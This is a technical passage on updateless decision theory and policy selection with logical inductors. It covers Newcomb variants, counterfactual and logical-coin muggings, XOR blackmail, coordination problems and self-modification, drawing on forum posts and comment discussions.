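The set of policies has to grow so that it eventually includes the best one, but it must grow slowly. Suppose it held 1,000 equally good policies and the inductor's estimates were off by up to 0.1 in either direction. The inductor would almost certainly have overrated the policy with the highest estimate by nearly 0.1. A trader could profit by betting against every policy with an estimate close to the top, which would correct the error, but only if the trader had time to search the whole set. abramdemski thinks some rate of growth probably works but did not calculate it.

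Most useful policies can be short programs because the inductor does the difficult computation. LIEDT is one of the possible policies, since it only looks up the expected payoff of each action at stage n and takes the action with the highest. The policy chosen at the early stage can therefore act like LIEDT wherever payoffs don't depend on predictions of the agent.

### Results against predictors

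Policy selection takes the 10 in the 5 and 10 problem because it eventually learns through exploration what each policy earns. It first outperforms LIEDT in Newcomb's problem with the weak predictor, which runs the inductor only to stage g(n). LIEDT takes both boxes against this predictor.

Suppose that in round 1,000,000 the predictor can reach stage 1,000. It can then run the inductor to stage 19, see which policy the agent has chosen, and respond to it. If it fills the box in proportion to its confidence in one-boxing, the best policy is always to take one box, which earns about 9. If it fills the box whenever that confidence is above 95%, the agent does slightly better with a policy that takes one box just over 95% of the time, which earns about

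0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 10 = 9.05.

By stage 1,000,000 the agent knows what is in the box and could gain 1 by taking both, but its policy forbids this. An equal predictor can also foresee the policy, so the agent earns about 9 against it too. The method fails if the predictor is too weak. If the predictor can reach only stage 10, the stage-19 inductor may already have worked out its forecast, and conditioning on a policy then no longer affects the forecast.

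A comment on *Predictable Exploration* explains why the older proof-searching agents can't use the same method. Such an agent could stop early, prove that the predictor will be able to prove it takes one box, and collect the million. But to use the short search to decide when to stop and when to think longer, it would need a moment early enough for the predictor to follow its choice and late enough for the agent to know that the predictor's proofs are sound. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length makes such a moment very unlikely. An inductor can learn from experience to trust the predictor's stronger logic, so it probably does have such a moment.

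Choosing a policy at the early stage, and not just an action, lets the agent make better use of what it learns later. *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy*, a 2018 post, describes an agent that takes its estimates for each action from the early stage. It one-boxes against the weak predictor but can't properly use later information. If some rounds carry a bonus for taking both boxes, and only a later stage can recognise them, the agent can't tell when to claim the bonus. The post tried to add to the early estimates whatever later information was independent of the agent's action, but its author afterwards added a note that the construction had major flaws. A policy can make the action depend on later information, so that the agent takes one box unless the stage-n inductor finds a bonus worth claiming.

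In XOR blackmail, the letter reaches the deductive process after stage f(n), so the agent can't take the letter as given when it chooses a policy at that stage. Unlike LIEDT and LICDT, it therefore compares policies over all rounds. The copy of the agent that the blackmailer tests also follows the chosen policy. Disasters are equally common under either policy, and paying averages −1.01 while refusing averages −0.02, so the agent refuses.

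In Garrabrant's version of counterfactual mugging, the deductive process outputs the bit for round 1,000,000 long after stage 19. An agent that chooses its policy at stage 19 can therefore pick the best of the four, which is to take the 5 only if the bit is 0, and earn 0.0575 on average instead of 0.010.

With a logical coin, the result depends on how hard the coin is to compute. Suppose that in round 1,000,000 Omega asks for $100 because some digit is even, and would have paid $10,000 if it had been odd. The agent chooses its policy at stage 19 and knows by stage 1,000,000 that the digit is even.

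| | Inductor can settle the digit by stage 15 | Inductor needs stage 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "even" at stage 19 | Near 1 | Near 1/2 |
| Value of a policy of paying | About −$100 | About $4,950 |
| What the agent does | Refuses | Pays |

A vague early suspicion that the digit is even makes little difference. At these stakes, a policy of paying looks worthwhile as long as the early stage gives "odd" a probability above 1/101, or about 1%.

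abramdemski also describes an agent whose creator built it to plant flowers but gave it some unrelated goal. The creator examined its code and ran it only after confirming that it would plant flowers. Planting is a nuisance for the agent, but not as bad as never existing. Once it knows that it exists, planting gains it nothing. An early stage that doesn't yet know whether the creator ran the agent will choose to plant. But an agent's deductive process may well contain sense data or axioms about the agent from the start. The early stage could then infer that it exists, and there would be no stage early enough to make the choice.

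### How early is early enough?

All these results depend on f. With f(n) = √n, the agent would choose its policy for round 1,000,000 at stage 1,000 and refuse to pay on either coin. With f(n) = log₂(log₂ n), it would choose at stage 4, when it would probably know neither digit but also little else. abramdemski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it works only if f is chosen well and doesn't specify how to choose it.

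The inductor also has little data at an early stage. If the deductive process reports the result of one round per stage, the inductor has only about 19 results at stage 19, although the agent has played nearly a million rounds. With ε at 1%, the chance that at least one of those 19 rounds was exploratory is about 17%.

An unlucky choice of inductor makes this much worse. If the first million days of prices are arbitrary, which the criterion allows, an agent with f(n) = log₂ n would choose its policies arbitrarily until round 2^1,000,000. The results above don't rule this out because they hold only in the limit as n grows.

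*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, a 2019 follow-up, asks what would protect the agent from its own early beliefs. (UDT is Wei Dai's updateless decision theory.) One available policy is to think for longer before settling on anything, and a sensible early stage would often choose it. But the early stage would have to know that its beliefs were poor, and the theory of logical induction doesn't guarantee that it would. The same knowledge would be needed in UDT 2, an informal proposal in which the agent decides how long to think before choosing a policy.

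In the comments on abramdemski's post, Richard Ngo suggested adding another layer, so that stage f(f(n)) chooses how stage f(n) will choose the policy. In round 1,000,000, stage 4 would decide how stage 19 chooses. Martín Soto replied that extra layers give more protection against learning too much but also produce more silly decisions, because the earliest stage ultimately determines the policy. Soto thinks the general problem is unsolvable, because to avoid both dangers the agent would have to know in advance which information it should use. According to abramdemski, the choice should follow human intuitions about which facts to treat as unsettled. An agent that chooses too early might let beings that we don't think exist control its behaviour, and one that chooses too late might miss chances to cooperate.

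Some information is safe to use. In *Doubts about Updatelessness*, Omega pays $2 if a bit is 1, provided that the agent would pay $1 if it were 0. An auxiliary bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, matches the main bit 75% of the time. A policy of always paying is worth

0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50.

If the agent pays only when the auxiliary bit is 1, it averages

0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625.

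The second policy is better if Omega leaves the auxiliary bit unchanged when it considers what the agent would have done. The post proves, for ordinary probabilities, that looking at information the predictor holds fixed never lowers the value of the best policy.

The early stage can use this result without seeing the auxiliary bit, since it can choose a policy under which the later stage looks at it. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could detect muggings at the beginning and commit to ignoring the coin. abramdemski replied that the agent's earliest beliefs are too poor for it to recognise a mugging, and that not all information can be neatly sorted into what to ignore and what to use. A policy can specify a response to each fact, but only if the early stage understands how the fact bears on the problem and what the predictor holds fixed.

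### Policies the agent can't revise

In an ordinary updateless theory, the agent that chooses the policy reasons as well as the agent that follows it. *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* points out that this fails when agents learn mathematics. Because the early agent can't list responses to discoveries it can't foresee, it has to hand control to a complicated program that it doesn't fully understand, much as a person might hand control to a more capable machine.

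The selected policy then controls the agent for the whole round. abramdemski asks whether, in a round with several successive decisions, the policy would ever have reason to switch to another. If it rated another equally fast policy higher, it could look up the inductor's beliefs about what that policy would do, and do the same. This suggests that one could prove some kind of consistency over time, but the policy might not be sophisticated enough to do the lookup. abramdemski would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without conflict between its earlier and later selves, and doubts that policy selection will lead to one.

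The policy can change between rounds as f(n) grows. Suppose Omega uses the same digit in every round and the inductor does not settle it until stage 1,000. The agent pays while f(n) is below 1,000. Around round 2^1,000, f(n) reaches 1,000, and if the digit is even, the agent refuses from then on. Omega would have to use harder and harder digits to keep the agent paying indefinitely.

This is also why policy selection doesn't solve Troll Bridge. The proof that stops the agent from crossing doesn't get harder to find in later rounds. However slowly f grows, the inductor eventually finds the proof by stage f(n), and the agent then crosses only when exploring. Stopping f from growing would prevent this, but then the early stage would never improve.

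abramdemski draws a more general conclusion about counterfactuals, meaning claims about what would happen if the agent did something else. To an outside observer, a decision problem is like a function into which different agents can be inserted to see how they do. To an agent inside the problem, it is already a fact what the agent will do. Going back to an earlier stage restores much of the outsider's view, because the action is still open there. But each stage gives a somewhat different view of what depends on what, and none of them is uniquely correct.

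### Two agents that both choose early

Choosing early helps against an opponent that adapts. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. If one driver decides never to swerve and the other can predict this, the other does best by swerving.

Two agents that both use policy selection can't both have this advantage. If each chooses its policy for round 1,000,000 at stage 19, neither can look up the other's choice before making its own. An agent whose f grows more slowly might choose at stage 4, and an opponent choosing at stage 19 could then see that choice and adapt to it. So both agents have a reason to choose earlier, when they know less. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". In the game of chicken, both agents might choose never to swerve, and crash.

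Agents usually learn what to expect from each other through repeated play, real or imagined. This learning uses later information, which an early choice excludes. Repetition also doesn't guarantee a good result, since players can settle into many patterns, including very bad ones. The post concludes that an agent can coordinate with itself by choosing from behind a veil of ignorance, but that separate agents have no reason to construct the same veil.

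Forum participants were still discussing this limitation in March 2026, in an exchange about trade between agents that cannot communicate. One participant recommended choosing policies early to help an agent coordinate its own actions across situations. But choosing early doesn't establish coordination between agents that had never considered each other. To coordinate, they might have to let some shared computation influence their policies, and so give up part of the ignorance that makes choosing early useful.

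### Early beliefs that answer later questions

In policy selection, the early stage chooses a complete policy before it knows what situation the agent will face. A proposal from 2024 would instead let the later agent describe its situation and ask what the early stage would have believed about it. The early stage would get a little extra computing time for each question, in proportion to the question's length.

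An ordinary logical inductor can't reliably answer most questions about what to do in each possible situation. By day m its traders have placed only a limited number of orders, so it has sensible prices for only a limited set of sentences. Most of these questions fall outside that set, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the length of their descriptions.

The inductor also cannot calculate one more price when somebody asks for it. A trader's bet on any sentence may depend on any price, so the market has to find all the prices for a day together. If traders could bet on infinitely many sentences, the market would have to solve an infinite system of mutually dependent prices, which no program can do. The market also has to check that each trader can cover its losses, which would require the trader's bets on every question that anyone might ask.

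The proposal solves both problems by restricting which prices traders may see. Sentences are arranged as if in a hotel with infinitely many floors, with sentences of length k on floor k. A trader betting on floor k on day m may look only at prices on floors up to k, from days up to m. Pricing a 20-character sentence on day 5 then requires solving at most 20 × 5 = 100 finite problems, one for each floor and day.

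The same arrangement also handles budgets. A trader starts each floor with the money it carried up from the floor below, plus any it left on that floor the day before. After placing its bets, it decides how much to leave and carries up the rest. The market can therefore check what the trader can afford on floor 20 without computing what the trader will do on floor 21. When the deductive process proves a sentence, the trader collects its winnings on the ground floor the next day.

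The proposal gives a natural answer to how obvious a logical coin must be before the agent refuses to pay. If Omega bases the mugging on the third digit of π, the agent refuses because the early stage already knows that the digit is 4. It also refuses if the coin is whether 206,892,346 is even, because the answer is obvious from the question. If the coin is the trillionth digit of π, the number in the question is only about a dozen digits long, and the early stage gets extra thinking time proportional to that length. This is far too little time to calculate the digit, so the early belief stays near 50% and the agent pays, even if it has since learned the answer.

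How Omega phrases the question can therefore matter. If Omega spent months specifying the billionth digit by writing its position as 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, the early stage could calculate the digit by the time Omega finished. The agent would then refuse to pay if the digit was even.

Under the restriction on prices, a trader can no longer correct the price of a short sentence by looking at a longer one, which rules out some of the usual arguments for consistent beliefs. For example, an agent's expected payoff today ought to equal the average of what it thinks it will expect tomorrow. If the two differ, a trader can normally profit from the gap, but sentences about tomorrow's expectations may be too long for the trader to use. The agent might then expect things to go badly in general but well in each particular case it is asked about.

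Beliefs about extremely long sentences will also be poor. A trader that keeps moving all its money to longer sentences never gets it back. A trader that avoids this has almost no money to bet on sentences above some length, so a more patient trader can set absurd prices there. The proposal's author is fairly sure that, for any constant c, the prices on day n can eventually be sensible for sentences up to c × n characters long. Much longer sentences could have sensible prices only on increasingly rare days.

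An agent should therefore ignore its early beliefs about situations too distant for them to cover, and consult a later stage instead. But very little money can push prices to extreme values, so a few careless traders could lead the agent to believe, at the early stage, that its choices matter enormously in all those situations. Making traders bid large sums for such claims might prevent this, but the author has not worked out how to run the auction. The author also could not get a full decision procedure built on these beliefs to behave sensibly.

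Demski and colleagues want to extend early beliefs to later questions by adding consistency rules. One rule, which they credit to Soto, requires an inductor that believes a general statement to believe each instance to the same degree, even when the instance is too long for the market to trade. Another requires the expected value of a sum to equal the sum of the expected values. They conjecture that some version of these rules would let an inductor support an updateless agent, and describe the version that Soto and Demski had built earlier as "not a very good one".

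## Whether an agent should act as if it did not know a mathematical fact

An agent that uses policy selection may pay Omega $100 because a digit of π is even, long after calculating the digit. Unlike a coin toss, the digit could not have turned out differently. People who defend paying usually avoid this difficulty by asking what the agent would have wanted before it did the calculation.

### The argument from self-modification

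Suppose an agent learns today that Omega will ask for $100 tomorrow if the trillionth digit of π is even, and would pay $10,000 if it is odd. The agent hasn't calculated the digit yet but will have by tomorrow. Someone offers to rewrite it into an agent that pays. If the agent considers even and odd equally likely, the offer is worth $4,950, so an agent that maximises its expected payoff accepts. An agent whose decision theory rules out paying would therefore choose to replace that theory, which is the lack of reflective stability that Garrabrant criticised.

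abramdemski (2015), in *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification*, had already used the idea as a definition. On that view, the correct account of what would follow if a mathematical fact were different is the one an agent would rewrite itself to have.

The argument covers less than it first seems to. An agent that is already 99.5% sure the digit is even values the offer at

0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50,

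and turns it down. So the argument supports paying only on facts that were still open when the agent could have committed itself. It gives no reason to pay on the third digit of π to an agent that knew the digit before it ever heard of Omega.

Nesov's agent also gets no warning. In a forum discussion of why anyone should pay, one participant agreed that agents should commit in advance but said that paying without a prior commitment needs a separate justification. Another replied that anyone who thinks about the problem now is already preparing for it. The first called this proof by definition, and the complaint seems fair. The offer shows only how an agent should respond to it. Extending that conclusion to an agent that never received the offer requires the further premise that a good theory makes such offers unnecessary.

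Philosophers of dynamic choice, who study plans carried out over time, don't all accept that premise. In the comments on Soto (2024), *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, one reader pointed out that a "sophisticated" chooser refuses to pay and is still dynamically consistent in the standard sense. It predicts that it will refuse tomorrow, so it never plans to pay and never abandons a plan. It does seem to lack a different property, which the academic literature calls self-recommendation. A theory is self-recommending if it is an acceptable choice of theory by its own standards. Soto had called a theory stable if an agent following it acts exactly as that agent would with the power to commit. The reader thought this came close to begging the question, since someone who believes that refusing is correct has no reason to judge a theory that way.

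An agent can want to rewrite itself without having a fault. If Omega threatened everything an agent valued unless it became some other kind of agent, it would give in under almost any decision theory. abramdemski made this point in the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness* and suggested a narrower test, under which an agent is inconsistent if it regrets the decisions that will follow from foreseeable changes in its beliefs during normal operation. The logical coin case meets this test, because nobody threatens the agent or tampers with it, and calculating digits is a normal part of what an inductor does.

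### Who receives the gain

The case for acting on earlier beliefs is stronger in some problems than in others. *Two Types of Updatelessness*, by abramdemski, divides these problems by who benefits.

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent that makes the decision is the one that gains. It finds the box full if it follows a policy of taking one box, and empty if it reasons from everything it knows. abramdemski calls such cases "all-upside". Counterfactual mugging is "mixed-upside", because the agent that pays loses $100 and the gain goes to a possible version of itself that it no longer believes is real. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the prior.

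One reader objected that the gains go to other possible selves in both cases. An agent that took both boxes when the box was full would be richer than the one-boxer, if it existed. The reader argued that the cases differ because a one-boxing policy changes which situations arise, while the agent whom Omega asks for money exists whatever its policy. abramdemski agreed, and added that an all-upside policy removes possible worlds in a way that is definitely an improvement, while a mixed-upside policy is a gamble.

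The right prior over mathematical facts is unclear, unlike the prior for a coin, but a policy that comes out ahead in every case doesn't need one. Consider a symmetrical mugging, in which Omega asks for $100 whether the digit is even or odd, and then gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid in the other case. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 on either parity, and one that always refuses gets nothing, so paying is better whatever the probability that the digit is even. Supporters of paying have offered this as evidence that it is rational to care about one's counterfactual selves. But it doesn't settle the original problem, where paying leaves the agent worse off if the digit is even.

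According to abramdemski, a theory can handle the all-upside cases without handling the others, as an earlier proposal called asymptotic decision theory did. Policy selection handles both types to some extent, and abramdemski finds it plausible that an agent should have two mechanisms, one that handles all-upside cases perfectly and another that offers weaker guarantees for the rest.

abramdemski thinks the weaker guarantees are needed because there is no natural line between being ignorant enough to pay and being too ignorant to understand the offer. One reader thought policy selection needed no defense, because the standard axioms for rational choice apply equally to whole strategies and single acts. abramdemski replied that the messy part is deciding how long to think before choosing the strategy. When asked later whether the distinction had produced any results, abramdemski was still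 using it but reported nothing significant.

### Knowing that a coin is hard

An agent might avoid having to decide which mathematical facts to act as if it did not know by paying only on coins that it knows are hard to determine. The proof-searching agent described earlier can't do this, because it can't rule out a medium-length proof that the digit is odd. If such a proof existed, the predictor could use it to prove "if the digit is even, the agent pays" for every agent, including those that refuse to pay, and would reward them all.

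Ruling this out is at least as hard as showing that no medium-length proof leads to a contradiction, since a contradiction would prove anything. The commenter who built the model concluded that an agent too weak to calculate the coin's result is also too weak to prove that the result is hard to calculate.

An inductor needs only a good guess that the digit is hard. abramdemski argued that if it can't guess this, it is right to allow for the predictor working out the digit too. The commenter then suggested that an agent could spend a small, fixed time choosing a successor program and hand over control to it. The successor would calculate the digit if the agent were merely betting on it, and would pay if Omega asked. So the objection about hardness applies mainly to agents that need certainty, although an inductor would still have to choose the successor using its poor early beliefs.

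### Whose ignorance should count?

Suppose Omega offers an agent $100 if the second prime number is 4, provided that the agent would give Omega $1 if it isn't. The second prime is 3, and hardly anybody would pay the $1. Another reader of *Two Types of Updatelessness* used this example to argue that the agent should consider how Omega chose this fact and use its real uncertainty about that, rather than return to its earlier ignorance of primes.

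abramdemski first objected that this would let Omega's beliefs replace the agent's. An agent shouldn't give up $10 in the real world for the sake of $1 million in a world it always thought incredibly unlikely, merely because Omega thought it likely. The reader came to agree that the agent should normally refuse in the prime-number case, but still held that Omega's method of choosing matters. If Omega deliberately searches for complicated false statements, an agent that pays will lose every time, even if each statement looks like a fair coin to it.

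The reverse can also happen. Suppose Omega picks statements by a process that is equally likely to produce true and false ones, and has now arrived at a plain contradiction. At the stakes above, a policy of paying on every false statement is worth

0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $1 = $49.50

per offer, and abramdemski accepted that an agent might pay even on the contradiction as part of such a policy.

An agent that knew every digit of π could still be unsure which digit Omega would pick. If Omega chooses the position at random, the agent can favour paying because of ordinary uncertainty about Omega, without imagining that any digit is different. But then it has to treat the present offer as one of many that Omega might have made. If it already knows that Omega was always going to use this digit, the argument no longer applies, and the agent must again ask what would have happened if the digit were odd.

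### Supposing a digit of π to be different

A variant of the logical inductor at first looked well suited to that question. *Universal Inductors* defines it as a computable sequence of probability distributions over infinite strings of 0s and 1s. If "the kth bit is 1" counts as a sentence for each k, the probabilities of these sentences must form a logical inductor whose deductive process outputs nothing.

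To reason about arithmetic, an agent pairs each sentence of arithmetic with a position in the string and conditions on the bits that correspond to theorems. Conditioning replaces the deductive process, so the agent can return to the distribution it had before conditioning. That distribution gives every finite string a positive probability in the limit, including strings that match π for a while and then differ from it.

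*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why this isn't the ignorance that an updateless agent needs. A short program generates π, so π takes less information to describe than a string that matches it for a very long time and then changes. Given a long enough opening stretch of π, an advanced universal inductor therefore assigns high probability to the true digits coming next, even without any axioms of arithmetic. Its uncertainty is about which string or theory it is dealing with, not about what a given computation will output.

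The 2018 post *Doubts about Updatelessness* considered what an inductor of this kind, taken at its limit, would do in a counterfactual mugging. Omega looks at a distant binary digit of π. If the digit is 0, Omega asks the agent for $1. If it is 1, Omega gives the agent $2, but only if the agent would have paid the $1 had the digit been 0. The agent chooses its policy after seeing an initial segment of π's digits, and by then it is nearly certain of the distant digit.

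- If the digit is 1, a policy of paying is worth about $2, because the agent expects that nobody will really ask it for money. It adopts the policy and collects.
- If the digit is 0, a policy of paying is worth about −$1. The agent refuses and loses nothing.

If the two digits are equally common, the agent averages $1 a round, while an agent that always pays averages $0.50. The agent can promise to pay when it sees a false digit because it would recognise one. If it sees a 0 where it knows the digit is 1, it concludes that it is in a situation Omega is only supposing, and it pays, losing no real money.

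That looks like cheating, because if the digit really were 0, the agent's own calculation would presumably give 0 as well. So Omega ought to alter the calculation along with the digit. The post's main argument is that there is no clean way to do this to an inductor, because its traders include every efficient program. Some calculate π by well-known methods and others by methods that nobody has invented yet. Some work on encrypted data, some estimate digits by random sampling, and some check themselves and report an error if anyone changes a bit. Omega would have to falsify all of these, then the mathematics they depend on, and eventually all of mathematics. The post compares this to asking what an algorithm that relies on a standard way of factoring matrices would output if matrices had no such factors, a question with no particular answer.

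Omega could instead alter only the calculations of π that it can find. But it may then treat two inductors differently even though they have the same beliefs about the real digit and differ only in how they reached them. Say the digit is 1 and both inductors know it. In inductor A, most of the money belongs to traders whose methods are too obscure for Omega to notice. In inductor B, it belongs to traders who use textbook methods. When Omega supposes that the digit is 0, A still believes it is 1, recognises that this is only a supposition, and pays. B now believes the digit is 0 and refuses. Omega therefore gives the prize to A but not to B.

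The post concludes that the problem is unfair in the sense used for other decision problems, since the payoff depends on how the agent thinks rather than what it does. An agent that knew how Omega would alter its beliefs might do best to rewrite itself to pay whenever it detected the alteration, as long as Omega ran the rewritten version. The post argues that these muggings are about controlling the computation a predictor runs and have little to do with caring about impossible worlds.

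Two comments on the post limit how far this goes. One observed that the whole point of a logical coin is that the agent can't predict it in advance, and no inductor at a finite stage has the digits that the limit has. The other described a mugging with no false digit in it:

1. At an early time nobody, including Omega, can learn anything about the parity of some digit.
2. Omega then fixes a probability p, equal to its estimate of how likely the agent is to pay $1 later if the digit is odd.
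3. Later, everybody can calculate the digit. If it is even, Omega gives the agent $10 with probability p. If it is odd, the agent may pay $1.

With p near 1, a policy of paying is worth about 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50. Omega doesn't have to suppose that a mathematical fact is false, because it makes its forecast before it knows whether the digit is even or odd. Garrabrant's formal mugging works in the same way, with a predictor that doesn't yet know the bit. So the argument about false digits is strong against an Omega that knows the digit and supposes it were different, but it doesn't apply to this kind of mugging.

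### Information that the predictor leaves alone

*Doubts about Updatelessness* also asks how much an agent should learn before it fixes a policy. In its example, looking at an auxiliary bit that matches the main bit 75% of the time raises the agent's average from $0.50 to $0.625. With a prize of $2 and a payment of $1, a policy of paying is worth

- 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25 if the auxiliary bit is 1
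- 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25 if the auxiliary bit is 0.

The agent does best to pay in the first case and refuse in the second, which gives it half of $1.25.

The general proof takes one step. Let X be the information on offer and let v(π, x) be the value of a policy π when X = x. Then

E[max over π of v(π, X)] ≥ max over π of E[v(π, X)],

because an agent that knows x can always choose the policy it would have chosen without knowing x, and sometimes it can find a better one.

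The result depends on Omega leaving X unchanged. Suppose that when Omega imagines the main bit as 0, it also imagines the auxiliary bit as 0. An agent that pays only when the auxiliary bit is 1 would then refuse in every case Omega imagines, so it would never win the $2. It would still pay $1 whenever the auxiliary bit was 1 and the main bit was 0, which happens in one round in eight, so it would average −$0.125 per round. An agent that always paid would still average $0.50, so in this version the agent should choose its policy before it looks.

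The post suggests that the same holds in mathematics, and that an agent should therefore learn everything that Omega's supposition leaves unchanged before choosing a policy. But its proof uses ordinary probabilities, so it doesn't strictly apply to logical inductors. The agent also needs to know what the supposition leaves unchanged, and for a digit of π that has no clear answer.

### Does being updateless mean refusing to learn?

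Soto argued in 2024 that agents face an unavoidable trade-off between learning a fact and keeping the benefits of not having acted on it. If the only use for the trillionth digit of π were to answer a quiz question, an agent could plan to calculate it, answer, and then forget it. But agents can't list in advance every situation in which acting on a fact will help or hurt them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never has to stay ignorant. It learns the digit and then reacts as its past self would have wanted it to in that situation. Soto accepted the correction and conceded that describing such agents as scared of information had been a caricature, but argued that the trade-off survives in a different form. The agent must still decide, from some earlier set of beliefs, whether to let its action depend on the digit, and agents with different early beliefs will decide differently.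 Soto's reply seems right for agents built on inductors, because Yudkowsky's description assumes a past self with sensible wishes about every situation, and an inductor's early stages don't provide one.

One commenter proposed the simple rule that an agent should choose its policy using everything it calculates and disregarding what it observes. Such an agent would pay Omega if the mugging depended on a coin toss, but refuse if it depended on a digit of π that the agent had worked out. The advantage is that it never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. The commenter accepted that the agent would lose some money to logical muggings, because the alternative looked so messy.

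Soto doubted that the boundary is sharp, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument against the distinction between truths of logic and truths of experience. The commenter saw no difficulty for an agent with a defined observation channel. But Omega's request does cause some trouble here, because if Omega asks for money only when the digit is even, the request is an observation that reveals a mathematical fact. Under the proposed rule, an agent would disregard that observation and pay, but would refuse an identical request after checking the digit itself. Soto also worried that other agents might not respect the boundary and would exploit those that did.

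*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, part of a series that tries to build an updateless decision theory for limited agents, considers which earlier self an agent should consult. It first gives a reason for the agent to wait before choosing. If one of two actions is worth 10 and the other 0, and each is equally likely to be the better one, choosing now has an expected value of 5, while choosing after finding out which is better is worth 10. Logical inductors converge to preferring to think for longer, provided they don't expect their later selves to misjudge the actions. The exception is when the agent faces a weak opponent that can see a commitment made now but can't foresee a later choice.

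When a decision affects situations that might have arisen instead, the post recommends using the beliefs of the latest self that didn't yet know which situation would arise. An earlier self would have put off the decision to be better informed, while a later one would consider the matter settled and see no reason to pay. The self who found that the digit was odd isn't a candidate, because there is no objective fact about what one would believe if the digits of π were different, and that self never had the power to bind anyone. The resulting commitments are also not absolute, so a promise made with one life at stake might not hold if keeping it would destroy the world.

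### Paying every week

An updateless policy might cost much more if the mugging is repeated. In a 2024 defence of open-minded updatelessness, abramdemski imagines Omega returning every week to ask for another $100 on the strength of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week. An updateless agent with a fixed prior considers each payment as worthwhile as the first, so it pays for ever, losing $10,000 in the first 100 weeks. abramdemski expected readers to lose patience at some point, and sooner if Omega used a digit of π instead of a coin. Several commenters were happy to keep paying, and pointed out that the repeated mugging is equivalent to a single one with higher stakes. abramdemski conceded that the example persuades only people who already share the intuition.

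In a second example, an agent starts out giving even odds to living on Earth or in a world of lizards who reward agents for refusing muggings on Earth. The reward is $20,000, and a policy of paying Omega on Earth is worth $4,950. Judged from the prior, refusing is worth half of $20,000, or $10,000, and paying is worth $2,475. The agent therefore refuses to pay Omega on Earth even after it becomes certain that the lizards don't exist. An ordinary learner would disregard the lizards as soon as it saw where it was. Agents need broad priors to learn, and broad priors contain a great many such worlds. One commenter expected worlds with opposite rewards to cancel out, but abramdemski thought they were unlikely to cancel completely.

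An open-minded agent may revise its prior when it becomes aware of new possibilities or thinks harder about which priors are reasonable. abramdemski supports this with a case in which people build an updateless agent but can't decide between two priors, one of which would lead to what they would consider a catastrophe. They would want the agent to find out which prior is really theirs and use it, rather than compromise between the two forever. Ignorance about which prior is correct therefore seems different from ignorance about a coin, and an agent has no reason to preserve it. A critic replied that another agent could punish this kind of learning too, so no boundary between what an agent should learn and what it should ignore is safe in general. abramdemski was content to assume that such punishment is rare.

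The essay doesn't say exactly when an agent should stop paying, but sketches one way to think about it, as a bargain between the possible worlds. Omega will come five times, and the agent has $500 in either world. If it pays k times, it ends with 500 − 100k dollars in one and 500 + 10,000k in the other. An agent that maximises the average pays all five times and is left with nothing in the world where it pays. A standard model of bargaining maximises the product instead:

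| Times paid | Money where it pays | Money where it wins | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops. abramdemski admits that this argument is not rigorous, partly because the agent gets nothing in return in the world where it pays, and so has no reason to bargain there.

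### Agents that keep their decision rule

An imagined opponent in the same essay objects that any departure from a fixed prior gives the agent a reason to rewrite itself. Demski, posting as abramdemski, replied that nobody had published a proof that an updateless agent avoids this. Demski and colleagues supplied some such proofs in 2025.

The theorem already described is for an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. An agent that chooses one action at a time, still using its prior, can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it will choose between a red and a green button twice, knowing which turn it is but not remembering its first choice. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, then its expected winnings are $4 for red and $2 for green, so it presses red. It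 would gain by rewriting itself to choose both actions together.

Demski and colleagues therefore assume that such failures don't happen. They also assume that each rewriting changes only one response, and that forcing a later action by rewriting has the same value as taking that action unforced. The agent knows that it will keep following its rule, but it doesn't have to know what it will do. Under these conditions, it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

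The paper acknowledges its weak points. One assumption requires the agent to know how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is, like a chess player who can value the next move without having found it. The assumption about forced actions is also substantial. A commenter on the 2024 essay had argued that a later decision may be correlated with facts that an earlier decision to rewrite is not, which would give the earlier self good reason not to trust the later one. The theorem excludes such cases by assumption.

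For a mathematical coin, the theorems support only part of the argument from self-modification. They describe an agent whose prior already assigns sensible values to its policies or actions, and show when that agent has no reason to abandon its rule. If such a prior made the digit equally likely to be odd or even, the agent would pay and would have no reason to become one that refuses. The theorems don't show how an inductor could acquire such a prior, and Demski and colleagues offer only a conjecture about how it might.
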